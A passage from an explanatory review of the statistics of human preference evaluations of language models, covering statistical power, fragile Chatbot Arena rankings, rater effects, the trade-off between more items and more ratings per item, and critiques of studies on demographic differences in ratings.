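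Lee tested a two-stage method that collects a few judgments on every type of prompt, then collects the rest on the types where the systems seem to differ most. This saves judgments if the difference is concentrated in a few types. Lee proves that if the difference is spread widely, no way of allocating judgments does substantially better, in the worst case, than sampling each type in proportion to how common it is.

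Real data mostly fit the second description. When Lee replayed existing Arena votes, the two-stage method did not raise average power and sometimes lowered it. On MT-Bench it raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1%, with most of the gain in a few pairs. Hand-picking types of prompt also means that the preference share no longer describes the mixture people actually type, a drawback that power does not measure.

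### How two votes changed first place

Chatbot Arena collects far more votes than an ordinary panel could, but its leading models can be very close. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes they would have to remove to change the leader. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the Bradley-Terry scores. Because they recalculated the scores, any change they report is real, though they may have missed even smaller sets of votes that would change the leader.

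Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to make two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. In each of the two votes, one of the GPT-4 versions had lost to a model ranked far below it. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, says in MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026) that many of the influential votes may have been mistakes such as misclicks, although nobody can know what the voters were thinking.

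Huang and colleagues chose those two votes because removing them had the most effect on the ranking. When they instead removed 1% of the votes at random, about 575 each time, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. Much of this fragility arises because the top two models were so close. With every comparison involving the second-placed model excluded, 38 votes had to be removed to unseat the leader.

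The Arena also publishes a ranking in which models can share a place if their confidence intervals overlap. Even in that ranking, removing 29 votes changed which models shared first place.

On MT-Bench, the researchers had to remove 92 of 3,355 judgments, or 2.7%, to change the leader. They suggest that expert raters and carefully written questions made its ranking more stable. They may be right, but the percentages exaggerate the contrast with the Arena. When two systems are compared directly, a lead that is only just significant amounts to about 1.96 × √n votes. That is 114 of 3,355 votes, or 3.4%, but 470 of 57,477 votes, or 0.8%. A large dataset can therefore support a significant lead that would vanish if less than 1% of the votes were removed. This comparison is rough, since the Arena's votes cover dozens of models. But the two versions of GPT-4 whose order depended on two votes were,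 for practical purposes, tied.

### What "no significant difference" means

Suppose 14 of 25 raters prefer B and 11 prefer A. The 95% interval for B's share runs from roughly 37% to 75%, so the data are compatible with a clear preference for A and with an even stronger one for B. The p-value is far above 0.05, and a report might say that the study found no significant difference between the systems. Readers may well take this to mean that the systems are about equally good. However, a panel of 25 will usually fail to find a significant difference even when 65% of people prefer B, as Card and colleagues' example shows.

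Lee recommends describing such a comparison as underpowered and reporting the smallest margin the study could reliably have detected. Solving the formula for the margin gives about 1.62/√n for 90% power. With 100 judgments the margin is 0.16, so the study could reliably detect only a share of 66% or more.

Showing that people like two systems about equally requires a different test. The evaluator first decides how small a difference would be unimportant, for example 5 percentage points from an even split, and then checks whether the whole confidence interval lies between 45% and 55%. Even if people like the two systems exactly equally, it takes about 1,300 independent judgments to have a 90% chance of passing this test.

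## Why many judgments from a few raters count for less

The sample size calculations so far assume that every judgment comes from a different person. Few studies meet this assumption, because recruiting and instructing people takes time. In most, each rater judges dozens or hundreds of items. Because of rater effects, these judgments provide less information than the same number of judgments from different people.

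### Five raters and 500 judgments

Suppose five raters each compare 100 pairs of texts, never the same pair twice, and together prefer system B in 56% of the 500 judgments. If the judgments were independent, the standard error would be √(0.56 × 0.44/500), or 0.022. The 95% interval would run from about 52% to 60%, so the evaluator would report a significant win for B.

But one of these raters might prefer B in 70% of pairs in the long run and another in 45%. Suppose that raters' long-run shares have a standard deviation of 0.10 in the population that supplied the panel. The panel's average then depends partly on which five people happened to join it, and its variance has two parts:

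variance = τ²/R + (p(1 - p) - τ²)/(R × m).

R is the number of raters, m is the number of pairs each one judges, p is the average share and τ is the standard deviation of the raters' long-run shares. The first part comes from which raters happened to be drawn, and the second from chance in their individual choices. The first is 0.01/5 = 0.0020 and the second is 0.2364/500 ≈ 0.0005. They add up to about 0.0025, so the correct standard error is about 0.050, more than twice the naive one.

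Dividing p(1 - p) by this variance gives the effective sample size. This is the number of independent judgments that would be equally precise, which is about 100 for the 500 judgments.

| Raters | Pairs each | Total judgments | Standard error | Equivalent independent judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.050 | 100 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.045 | 120 |
| 5 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.045 | 123 |
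| 20 | 25 | 500 | 0.031 | 253 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 0.024 | 430 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.022 | 500 |

The first part of the variance does not contain m, so extra pairs cannot reduce it. However many pairs five raters judge, their standard error cannot fall below 0.045. By the earlier formula, detecting a 56% preference with 90% power takes 731 independent judgments, and the judgments of five such raters can never be worth close to that many independent ones. Reaching that power would take about 30 raters even if each judged an unlimited number of pairs, and about 36 if each judged 100.

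The simplest correct analysis is to calculate each rater's preference share and treat the five shares as the data. Their standard deviation would typically be about 0.11, slightly above 0.10 because each share also includes some chance variation, and dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 0.050 again. Because a standard deviation estimated from five numbers is imprecise, the interval also needs a multiplier of 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96. It runs from about 42% to 70%, which includes 50%, so the result no longer shows a clear win for B.

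Analysing the judgments as if they were independent does the most harm when people in general have no preference. Five raters judging 100 pairs each would then still produce a "significant" winner about 38% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With 1,000 pairs each, that would rise to about 76%, because the extra judgments would make the test better at detecting the tastes of those five people.

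Statisticians often express the same loss through the correlation ρ between two judgments by one rater. They divide the total number of judgments by a design effect, which is 1 + (m - 1)ρ when every rater judges m pairs. In the example, ρ is only 0.04, but with 100 pairs per rater the design effect is about 5. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies this reasoning to different people who work for the same vendor, in the same region or under similar conditions. Their judgments may be correlated even if each person gives only one. According to the paper, nobody had directly measured this correlation among the raters whose preferences train language models, so a hundred contractors from one vendor may provide less information than a hundred independent people, by an unknown amount.

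### Rater effects in real panels

The standard deviation of 0.10 is invented, but real raters can differ by at least that much. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates each compared 60 pairs of short stories. Each pair had one story by a model trained to reason at length and one by a model without that training. Individual students preferred the reasoning model's story in 36.7% to 80% of their pairs. If all seven had identical tastes, their percentages would typically spread over only about 17 points by chance.

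The study estimated how much of the variation came from readers and how much from stories. Its estimates for overall preference imply a standard deviation between readers of roughly 0.12 to 0.19, though seven readers are too few to estimate this precisely. In one comparison, the readers preferred GPT-5 to the older GPT-4o in 62.9% of 140 judgments. Treating the judgments as independent would give an interval of about 55% to 71%, making the preference statistically significant. Allowing for differences between readers and between stories widens the interval to 45.7% to 80.8%, about what 30 independent judgments would give.

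Larger collections of judgments can rest on even fewer people. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) re-examined their own benchmark, in which eight language models summarised the emotion of a sentence in emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers rated every model's output for 290 sentences on a five-point scale, giving 6,960 ratings. Under the usual test, which compares the models' average ratings sentence by sentence, 19 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly. When they treated the three raters as the sample, none did. Removing one rater put Claude 3 Haiku first in the ranking, and removing a different one put it last.

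The three annotators also differed in generosity, with average ratings from 2.86 to 4.35, but this had little effect on the ranking because everyone rated every model, so a generous annotator raised all the scores alike. The ranking was less reliable because annotators favoured different models. One gave about a third of a point more for each additional emoji, while another showed no clear preference for longer answers. Pairwise comparisons also remove differences in generosity, but they don't remove these differences in preference. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a reliable ranking would need about 27 annotators, and that with only three, no number of sentences would be enough.

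Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, found that the most common significance tests in summarisation research assume independent judgments, although raters in almost every study judged several summaries. They then simulated studies in which all systems were equally good but annotators differed as much as in the paper's own data. With three annotators rating all 100 documents, standard tests gave false positives in about 40% of trials. Even with 60 annotators, the false-positive rate was about three percentage points too high.

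They recommend two remedies. One is to use a mixed-effects model, which estimates the differences between systems, between annotators and between documents together. The other is to give each annotator or team a separate block of documents, average the judgments within each block and test the averages, as in the analysis of five shares above. The second method is easier, but the evaluator has to plan the blocks before collecting data.

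### Tracking raters across items in DICES-350

To study how much these habits matter, researchers need data in which many people judged the same items and each person has a persistent identifier. Such data are rare, but *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes one collection, DICES-350, built to study differences of opinion about chatbot safety. It contains 350 conversations of up to five turns in which people deliberately tried to provoke a chatbot into an undesirable or unsafe reply. All 123 raters, who lived in the United States, judged every conversation against 16 safety criteria, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about topics such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation.

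The researchers later removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 each rated every conversation, producing 36,400 sets of ratings. A typical dataset has three to five raters per item.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used these data to ask what happens to significance tests once a simulation keeps track of who gave which rating. They relied on the bootstrap, which imitates repeating a study by drawing from the existing data at random, with replacement. They drew at more than one level, first items and then raters, in three ways:

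- In the **fixed-panel scheme**, the simulation draws one set of raters and uses their ratings on every item it has drawn.
- In the **anonymous scheme**, it draws a new set of raters for each item, so nobody's habits carry over from one item to the next.
- In the **batch scheme**, it draws batches of items that the same people had rated, then items and raters within each batch.

In the fixed-panel scheme, a very strict rater affects the judgments of every item, so a panel that happens to include two such people will produce noticeably different judgments from a panel with none. In the anonymous scheme, strict raters each judge only a few items, so their influence averages out.

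The fixed-panel scheme closely resembles the method in Owen's *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007), which treats the data as a grid with, for example, raters as rows and items as columns. The method draws rows and columns separately and keeps the cells where they cross. Evaluators can use it on preference data too, and it matters whether they redraw the raters or only the items. In the story study, GPT-5 beat GPT-4o in at least 99.9% of the repetitions that redrew the pairs of stories but kept the same seven readers. The win was not significant once the analysis also allowed for variation between readers.

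Pandita and colleagues then compared two artificial models. A simulated panel supplied the reference ratings. Model A's answers were a fresh draw of human ratings for the same items, so A matched human opinion as well as another panel would. Model B's answers were a similar draw with a fraction changed at random. Since A is better by construction, a good test should find a small p-value. To calculate the p-value, the researchers also shuffled A's and B's answers together to see how large a difference arises when the models are equivalent.

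They repeated this for total budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and for 1 to 100 ratings per item, and scored the models in eight ways. Two of these show the main pattern. One is how often a model's majority answer matches the panel's, and the other is how closely the model's proportions of each answer match the panel's. The table gives the smallest budget at which A beat B significantly, with the number of ratings per item and the p-value in brackets. It includes a second dataset, in which 17,280 people judged the toxicity of social media comments in batches of 20.

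| Data and share of B's answers changed | Scoring | Raters not tracked | Raters tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350, 30% | Majority answer | 5,000 (40 per item, p = 0.019) | 5,000 (40 per item, p = 0.045) |
| DICES-350, 30% | Proportions | 1,000 (40 per item, p = 0.020) | 1,000 (100 per item, p = 0.032) |
| DICES-350, 20% | Majority answer | 25,000 (20 per item, p = 0.017) | Not reached at 50,000 |
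| DICES-350, 20% | Proportions | 1,000 (80 per item, p = 0.046) | 2,500 (100 per item, p = 0.039) |
| Toxicity, 30% | Majority answer | 500 (1 per item, p = 0.035) | 2,500 (1 per item, p = 0.009) |
| Toxicity, 30% | Proportions | 500 (9 per item, p = 0.011) | 1,000 (20 per item, p = 0.034) |

For the larger difference between models in DICES-350, tracking raters increased the p-values but did not increase the number of ratings needed for significance under seven of the eight scoring methods. But the researchers tested the number of ratings in large steps, so they would have missed a moderate increase. For the smaller difference, ignoring raters' habits had a much greater effect. An evaluator who planned a study using the anonymous scheme might collect 25,000 ratings and expect a significant result from the majority answers, but with a fixed panel, 50,000 were not enough. In the toxicity data,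 tracking raters multiplied the number of ratings needed by two to five, depending on the scoring method.

The best number of ratings per item also rose for some scoring methods. For proportions, it rose from 40 to 100 in DICES-350 and from 9 to 20 in the toxicity data. It didn't change for majority answers, staying at 40 in DICES-350 and 1 in the toxicity data.

These figures have two major limitations. First, both datasets contain ratings of safety or toxicity, not preferences between texts. Raters may differ more or less when they choose between two chatbot replies, so the budgets don't carry over to preference studies, although the mechanism does. Second, the simulations can only reuse the raters and items in the datasets. A budget of 50,000 with one rating per item needs 50,000 items, so the simulation draws repeatedly from the same 350 conversations. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge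 that this is a poor substitute for very large collections of real ratings.

### More items or more ratings per item?

Pandita and colleagues conclude that builders of evaluation datasets should seriously consider having more annotators respond to each item. Members of the same group had earlier found in simulations that, with a fixed budget, as many as 100 responses per item could give more reproducible results than fewer (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*). They treated the responses as an anonymous sample, so their simulations did not include rater effects that persist across items.

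Research on translation led to the opposite advice. For *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected error annotations from professional translators, seven working on English to German and six on English to Chinese. Three translators judged every system's version of each of 181 documents. The researchers drew subsets of these annotations to simulate smaller studies, and measured how often a repeat study preserved the direction of every significant difference in the first. For the same total number of ratings, rating each document once consistently gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

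Riley and colleagues warn that this may not hold for non-experts or other tasks. However, Steen and Markert got a similar result with crowd workers who rated the coherence and repetitiveness of summaries. For the same number of judgments, giving each annotator different documents always provided at least as much statistical power as having several annotators judge the same ones.

The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because "more raters" can mean more ratings per item or more distinct people across the study. As Steen and Markert point out, 100 summaries with three ratings each could involve three people or 300. Only 26 of the 95 summarisation studies they surveyed described their design fully enough to tell.

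If raters share the work equally, the variance of an average preference share depends on all three numbers:

variance = (variance between raters)/(people) + (variance between items)/(items) + (remaining variance)/(items × ratings per item).

Suppose that preference shares vary among the invented raters with a standard deviation of 0.10, as before, and also vary from item to item with a standard deviation of 0.20. An evaluator who can pay for 1,000 judgments could allocate them in several ways.

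| Items | Ratings per item | People | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0.066 |
| 200 | 5 | 5 | 0.049 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.047 |
| 200 | 5 | 100 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 0.018 |

Having 100 people do the rating instead of five cuts the error by more than half. Collecting one rating per item instead of five also helps, but less. But 100 people are no use if they judge only ten items, because the average then depends on which ten prompts the evaluator picked.

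Riley and colleagues varied the number of documents and the ratings per document but used the same six or seven translators throughout. A second rating therefore added no new people and used money that could have paid for rating another document. In the fixed-panel scheme, by contrast, everyone rates every item, so going from 40 to 100 ratings per item also adds 60 people. Some of the apparent benefit of repeated ratings may come from the larger panel, and the simulations can't separate the two effects.

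The translation result also gives little guidance on how large a panel should be. Its simulated studies all draw on the same seven translators, so a ranking could be very stable among them and still change with a different seven.

Another experiment, reported in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026), varied the numbers of raters and sentences separately, though its raters judged synthetic speech. It collected over 120,000 pairwise comparisons from 1,915 speakers of ten Indian languages and measured how closely rankings from smaller samples matched the ranking from all the data. Close agreement took about 100 raters for seven systems and about 200 for five. With 200 raters, it took about 1,000 sentences for five or seven systems and about 500 for three. The systems were far apart, with the best winning 70% of its comparisons and the worst 19%, and the uncertainty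 around individual scores was still considerable at these sample sizes, so closely matched systems would need more raters and more sentences.

### Averages and the spread of opinion

The studies also conflict because they estimate different things. Riley and colleagues wanted to rank systems by their average quality, and errors on single documents tend to cancel out in an average. Pandita and colleagues compared a model's answers with human answers item by item, so uncertainty about what people think of each item matters much more.

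Pandita, Homan and two colleagues at Google had already found that the best way to split a budget between items and ratings per item depends on the measure. In *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), measures that reflect the full distribution of answers gained most from additional ratings per item. The smallest adequate budget was often 1,000 ratings or fewer, almost always with more than ten per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend, as a rule of thumb, collecting more items to match the majority's answer and more ratings per item to capture the range of opinion. One exception is DICES-350, where even the majority answer required 20 to 40 ratings per item, perhaps because many of the conversations divide people so closely that a few votes can tip the majority.

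Korn and Welty illustrate the choice with a restaurant, where either 1,000 people each try one meal or 20 people each try the same 50 meals. The first plan has fifty times as many people, which is a large advantage for judging the restaurant as a whole, but the second gives much more information about whether diners disagree over a particular dish.

Five ratings are too few to reliably distinguish an item that divides people evenly from one where 80% prefer the same text. If people are evenly divided, five raters will still split 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 about 38% of the time, and either split looks like broad agreement. If 80% prefer one text, it will get three votes or fewer about 26% of the time. With 100 ratings, the standard error of an item's preference share is at most 0.05, which is small enough to tell the two cases apart.

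Two ratings per item, spread over many items and many people, are enough to estimate how much people disagree on average. The proportion of items on which the two raters differ is an unbiased estimate of how often two randomly chosen people would disagree. But two ratings are not enough to identify which items divide people, because two raters can easily agree by chance on a divisive item or disagree on one that most people would judge the same way.

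Measuring how much people's overall tastes vary requires many people who each judge enough items to reveal a tendency. If five raters' shares are measured very precisely and have a standard deviation of 0.10, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.06 to 0.29. At the upper end, 500 judgments from five people would carry only as much information as about 15 independent ones.

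The precision of a comparison between demographic groups also depends on the number of raters in each group. After the removals, DICES-350 had 21 Asian and 25 white raters, who together supplied 16,100 sets of ratings. If members of each group differed among themselves as much as the invented raters do, the gap between the two groups' averages would have a standard error of about three percentage points, however many conversations they judged.

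## Gender, age and race in ratings of summaries and chatbot replies

In *Evaluation of Summarization Systems across Gender, Age, and Race*, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2021) asked people in the United States which of two machine summaries of the same short Wikipedia biography they preferred. They recruited the raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and believed their study was the first detailed comparison of summarisation systems across demographic groups.

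TextRank, from 2004, picks the sentences most closely connected to the rest of the text. MatchSum, from 2020, uses a language model to pick the set of sentences closest in meaning to the whole text. On a standard set of news articles, MatchSum had scored 0.44 for word overlap with human summaries and TextRank 0.33, so the researchers had reason to expect a visible difference. But they cut each biography to at most five sentences and had both systems select two or three, so the two summaries could easily share sentences.

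The study collected 1,994 judgments on 975 biographies. Women made up 40.2% of the raters, and people under 30 made up 37.5%. About 71% of the raters were white and 19% were Black, while Asian, American Indian and Hispanic raters each made up 3.5% or less. The paper does not give the number of raters. The last column below excludes judgments with no choice.

| Raters | Chose TextRank | Chose MatchSum | No choice | Preference share for TextRank |
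|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48.1% | 45.4% | 6.5% | 51.4% |
| Women 30 and over | 37.9% | 56.5% | 5.6% | 40.1% |
| Men under 30 | 39.6% | 53.1% | 7.3% | 42.7% |
| Men 30 and over | 39.7% | 51.1% | 9.2% | 43.7% |

### Did young women prefer the older system?

Jørgensen and Søgaard's figures do not support their report that young women significantly preferred TextRank (p < 0.01). If gender and age were unrelated in the panel, women under 30 supplied about 300 judgments (0.402 × 0.375 × 1,994), of which about 281 expressed a choice. The standard error of these women's preference share is then about 3 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 46% to 57%. The two-sided p-value is about 0.63.

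The estimate of 300 could be well off, but even if young women had made all 1,994 judgments, a lead of 2.7 points would not be statistically significant (p-value of about 0.21).

There is, however, some evidence that young women liked TextRank more than other raters did, although they were themselves about evenly divided between the systems. With the group sizes estimated in the same way, the other raters combined had a preference share for TextRank of about 42%, nine points lower than young women. The gap has a standard error of about 3 points and a p-value of about 0.005. The published p-value may well refer to this comparison.

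The evidence for even the nine-point gap assumes that the judgments are independent. If only ten women supplied those 300 judgments, and they differed as much as the hypothetical raters in the previous section, the p-value would rise to about 0.05. Mechanical Turk workers often complete many tasks in a row, so it is quite possible that a small number of young women supplied the judgments.

Young women were the only group whose preferences stood out. Gender alone made almost no difference, with TextRank's preference share at about 44% among women of all ages and about 43% among men. Younger and older raters differed by about 4 points, with a p-value near 0.1.

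The gap also would not have changed which system won. If the panel had included no young women, TextRank's overall share would have been about 42% instead of 44%. A difference of nine percentage points in a group that supplies 15% of the judgments moves the total by less than 1.5 points, which would matter only in a much closer comparison.

### Dozens of subgroups and a repeated row

Two genders, two age bands and five racial groups can be combined into 53 groups, from "women" to "Asian men under 30". If the groups did not differ, testing each one at the 5% level would still produce two or three significant results on average. Jørgensen and Søgaard also repeated their analysis separately for biographies of men and of women, which adds chances of a false positive.

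The researchers corrected for multiple tests, and nine groups still differed significantly from other raters. These include raters aged 30 and over, American Indian raters and young Asian raters, but not young women or young Black raters, the two groups the paper emphasises. By the rough calculation above, the result for young women would remain significant after the usual correction only if the researchers had run fewer than ten tests. On the same assumptions, American Indian women aged 30 and over, who are among the nine groups, supplied about a dozen judgments.

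The paper makes the same claim about young Black raters as about young women. The young Black raters chose TextRank 49.0% of the time and MatchSum 43.1%, and made no choice 7.8% of the time. If age and race were unrelated, this group supplied about 140 judgments, and the p-value for a preference is about 0.46. The true number of judgments may be smaller, since 25, 22 and 4 out of 51 would give the same percentages, with TextRank ahead by three judgments.

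The table of preferences by race in *Evaluation of Summarization Systems across Gender, Age, and Race* probably contains a copying error. It gives identical results for white raters under 30 and those aged 30 and over: 43.6% for TextRank, 53.5% for MatchSum and 2.9% with no choice. Two groups of several hundred judgments each would very rarely match on all three figures. The anonymous draft that the researchers submitted for review has the same repeated row, so the error probably dates from before publication. Because white raters made up most of the panel, the table can't show whether age affects preferences in the same way across racial groups.

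Ratings of individual qualities are largely inconclusive. Hispanic raters found TextRank's summaries more informative and more useful than MatchSum's, a difference the researchers call significant. But Hispanic raters under 30 chose MatchSum 59.3% of the time. Hispanic raters of all ages supplied only about 40 judgments, so either result could easily be due to chance.

To explain the choices of young women and young Black raters, Jørgensen and Søgaard trained a simple statistical model to predict those choices from features of the summaries. One of the best predictors was whether TextRank had included the opening sentence of the biography, which it did in more than half of its summaries, twice as often as MatchSum. Jørgensen and Søgaard suggest that these raters wanted an introduction to the person. That may be true, but the data do not establish the preference they were trying to explain.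 If a liking for opening sentences drives such choices, an evaluator would learn more by varying the opening sentence than by comparing groups.

The study also tested whether systems' automatic scores depend on who writes the human reference summaries. Mechanical Turk workers picked the three most important sentences from each biography, and MatchSum's output overlapped most with the selections of white men. Its word-overlap score was 0.436 against their summaries, 0.418 against those of white women, 0.371 against those of other women and 0.347 against those of other men. The gap between all men and all women was smaller, 0.417 to 0.407. However, the researchers collected only about one summary per biography, so the groups mostly summarised different biographies, which may explain some of the difference.

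The paper describes the work as a first attempt, notes that some groups were too small, and calls for follow-up studies with larger and more balanced samples.

### Ratings from 1,095 people in two countries

A later study, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), had many more raters. It used the research platform Prolific to recruit 563 people in the United States, 525 in Germany and seven who did not give a country. Each person rated only five chatbot replies for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, emotional awareness and stereotypical bias, which produced 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each quality.

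All the prompts concerned gender, and some were openly hostile, such as a question about why Australian women are so aggressive and stupid. The researchers used a chatbot without safety training and sometimes told it to answer in a role, such as a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. They wanted replies that people might judge differently, so the results are weak evidence about replies to everyday questions.

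A mixed-effects model of the ratings included country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity together, with terms for the individual participant and the instruction given to the chatbot.

The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of an event in two groups. The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 75% means odds of 3. Ali and colleagues write that men rated replies "18% less toxic" than women did, but this is based on an odds ratio of 0.821, which means that men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were about 18% lower, not that their toxicity scores were 18% lower.

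If a woman has a 50% chance of agreeing that a reply is toxic, an otherwise similar man has a 45% chance (0.821/1.821). If her chance is 10%, his is about 8%. The table converts all seven statistically significant results the same way.

| Groups compared | Quality | Odds ratio | Agreement in the first group when it is 50% in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 45% |
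| Men and women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 | 44% |
| Aged 51–60 and 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 | 37% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 | 56% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 56% |
| Black and white participants | Sensitivity | 1.58 | 61% |
| Black and white participants | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 59% |

The gender gap in toxicity ratings is about 5 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 8. It is probably real but modest, and it comes from replies about gender, where one might expect men and women to differ most. Men and women did not differ significantly in their ratings of helpfulness, sensitivity or emotional awareness.

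The analysis contains 70 comparisons, 14 for each quality, so about three or four would be significant by chance if no group differed. Only three of the seven significant results would clearly remain so after a strict correction for multiple comparisons: men's lower ratings for bias, Black participants' higher ratings for sensitivity, and lower helpfulness ratings from people aged 51 to 60. The last result is puzzling because neither the age group below nor the one above rated helpfulness much differently from the youngest adults. The sample had 94 people aged 51 to 60 and 46 people over 60.

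Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any quality. For toxicity, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.80 to 1.07, which makes this more informative than a null result from a small panel. If an American has a 50% chance of calling a reply toxic, a comparable German's chance lies between about 45% and 52%. Any average difference between the countries was therefore small, at least among Prolific users reading these replies in English and in German translation. People in two wealthy Western countries may also differ less than people in countries further apart.

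These ratings cannot show directly whether the groups prefer different replies. If women rated every reply as slightly more toxic than men did, both would still rank the replies in the same order, as with the generous annotator in the Bangla emoji study. Groups favour different systems only when the gap between their ratings varies from reply to reply, which the mixed-effects model did not test.

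Ali and colleagues trained one copy of each of seven small language models on women's toxicity ratings and another on an equal number of men's. A separate language model then scored the replies for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, and the copies trained on women's ratings averaged 0.035 lower than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores also differed, by 0.049 between models trained on liberal and conservative participants' ratings and by 0.046 between those trained on white and Black participants' ratings. All three differences were statistically significant.

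However, the calculation treats the seven models as the sample. All seven learned from the same women and the same men, who had rated different random selections of replies. Another set of women might have produced a different result. Training models on two random halves of the women's ratings would show how large a difference can arise between groups of the same gender.

### Preferences among replies to moral dilemmas

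Rankings of whole systems can vary even more depending on who judges them. In *Your Mileage May Vary*, Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco (2025) reanalysed more than 1,300 pairwise comparisons of nine language models' replies to personal dilemmas, such as whether to lend a relative money when you are short of it yourself. The sample included 113 women and 93 men, with 181 people from the United Kingdom and 26 from the United States.

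For each group, the researchers ranked the models by how often each beat a reference model, Qwen1.5-32B. Qwen1.5-110B's position differed by up to seven places between the British and American rankings. The researchers conclude that demographic divides are significant and that national context may shape what people expect from advice.

The paper reports how each group ranked the models but gives no preference shares, confidence intervals or significance tests for the differences between rankings. Its significance tests cover only the participants' scores on an empathy questionnaire. Ranks alone are hard to interpret because a tiny decrease in a model's win rate can drop it several places if other models have similar win rates.

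The American ranking is uncertain because it rests on few comparisons. Participants made about six each, so the 26 Americans made about 160, or about 20 for each of the eight models other than the reference if they were spread evenly. With 20 comparisons, the 95% interval for a model's win rate extends about 22 points in either direction. If all eight models were equally good, chance would typically put the highest win rate at about 66% and the lowest at about 34%. A difference of seven places between countries is therefore weak evidence about nationality. The gender rankings rest on perhaps 70 to 90 comparisons per model, which still leaves a margin of error of 10 points or more.

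Wang and colleagues suggest that empathy explains some of the differences. People who scored above the median for empathy ranked Llama 3 70B first or second, although it came fifth overall, and people with low scores put Qwen1.5-110B first or second. Women scored higher than men on both kinds of empathy the questionnaire measures, and tended to rank Llama higher and Qwen lower.

The comparison of countries does not fit this explanation. The paper states that British participants had more empathy than Americans, but its table shows the opposite, with average scores for sharing others' emotions of 2.94 in the UK and 3.18 in the US. Despite their lower average score, the British participants ranked the models more like the high-empathy group than the Americans did.

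Even if empathy influences preferences, gender is a poor measure of it. On the scale for sharing others' emotions, women averaged 3.18 and men 2.97, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 in each group. A randomly chosen woman would score higher than a randomly chosen man only about 61% of the time. A panel balanced by gender could still contain far too many or too few empathetic people.

Educational background may also explain some apparent gender differences. In a master's thesis, *Findings on Preferences Between Human and Artificial Data Summaries*, Swedin (2025) reports that women without a background in science or technology tended to prefer human-written data summaries, while men with such a background tended to prefer AI-generated ones. Other groups fell in between. Researchers who record only gender could attribute some effects of education to gender, especially if the men and women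 in their sample studied different subjects.

### A null result from 57 employees

Small studies can also fail to detect real differences between groups. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses*, Candello, Azmat and colleagues (2025) asked 57 employees of one multinational company to choose between harmful or biased chatbot replies and versions that a second model had rewritten to remove the harm. Participants made 12 choices each, 684 in total, and chose the rewritten reply 66.8% of the time.

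The researchers found no significant effect of location, first language or experience on this overall preference, and described the preference as consistent across diverse populations. The paper's counts show how large a difference the study could have missed.

| Groups | Chose the rewritten reply | Gap | Gap detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 people in the Americas, 23 elsewhere | 68.6% and 64.1% | 4.5 points | About 13 points |
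| 33 native English speakers, 24 others | 68.7% and 64.2% | 4.5 points | About 13 points |

The last column allows for rater effects as large as those in the earlier invented example. Without rater effects, the detectable gap would still be about 10 points. So the study could easily have missed a difference of 5 or even 10 points between regions. Most of the significant differences that Ali and colleagues found are no larger than this when expressed in the same way.

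The study had even less power to detect differences by experience. Only 8 people had no experience with AI and only 6 had ever done annotation work, so the study could reliably detect only gaps of at least about 18 and 20 points, respectively. The published response counts also don't match the numbers of participants. The table attributes 96 choices to people with AI experience and 588 to people without it, but the 49 people with experience should have made 588 choices, at 12 each.

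The null result also applies only to overall preference. Participants chose between replies on four criteria, and non-native English speakers were much less likely than native speakers to choose the rewritten version when judging fairness. Candello and colleagues report an 85% reduction (p = 0.0002). If that is a reduction in the odds, as their other percentages appear to be, about 96% of native speakers and 77% of non-native speakers chose the rewritten version on fairness. Fairness accounted for a quarter of the choices, so this 19-point gap would be enough to produce the whole 4.5-point gap in overall preference.

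They also report that annotation experience affected judgments of relevance, but the p-value was about 0.04 or 0.05 and only six people had such experience. With four traits and four criteria, at least 16 comparisons were possible, so one result like this is unsurprising. The language effect on fairness is much harder to dismiss as chance, though it rests on three prompts and employees of a single company. The abstract mentions the significant influences but not the null result for overall preference, so someone who read only the abstract would get the opposite impression from the one that part of the results gives.

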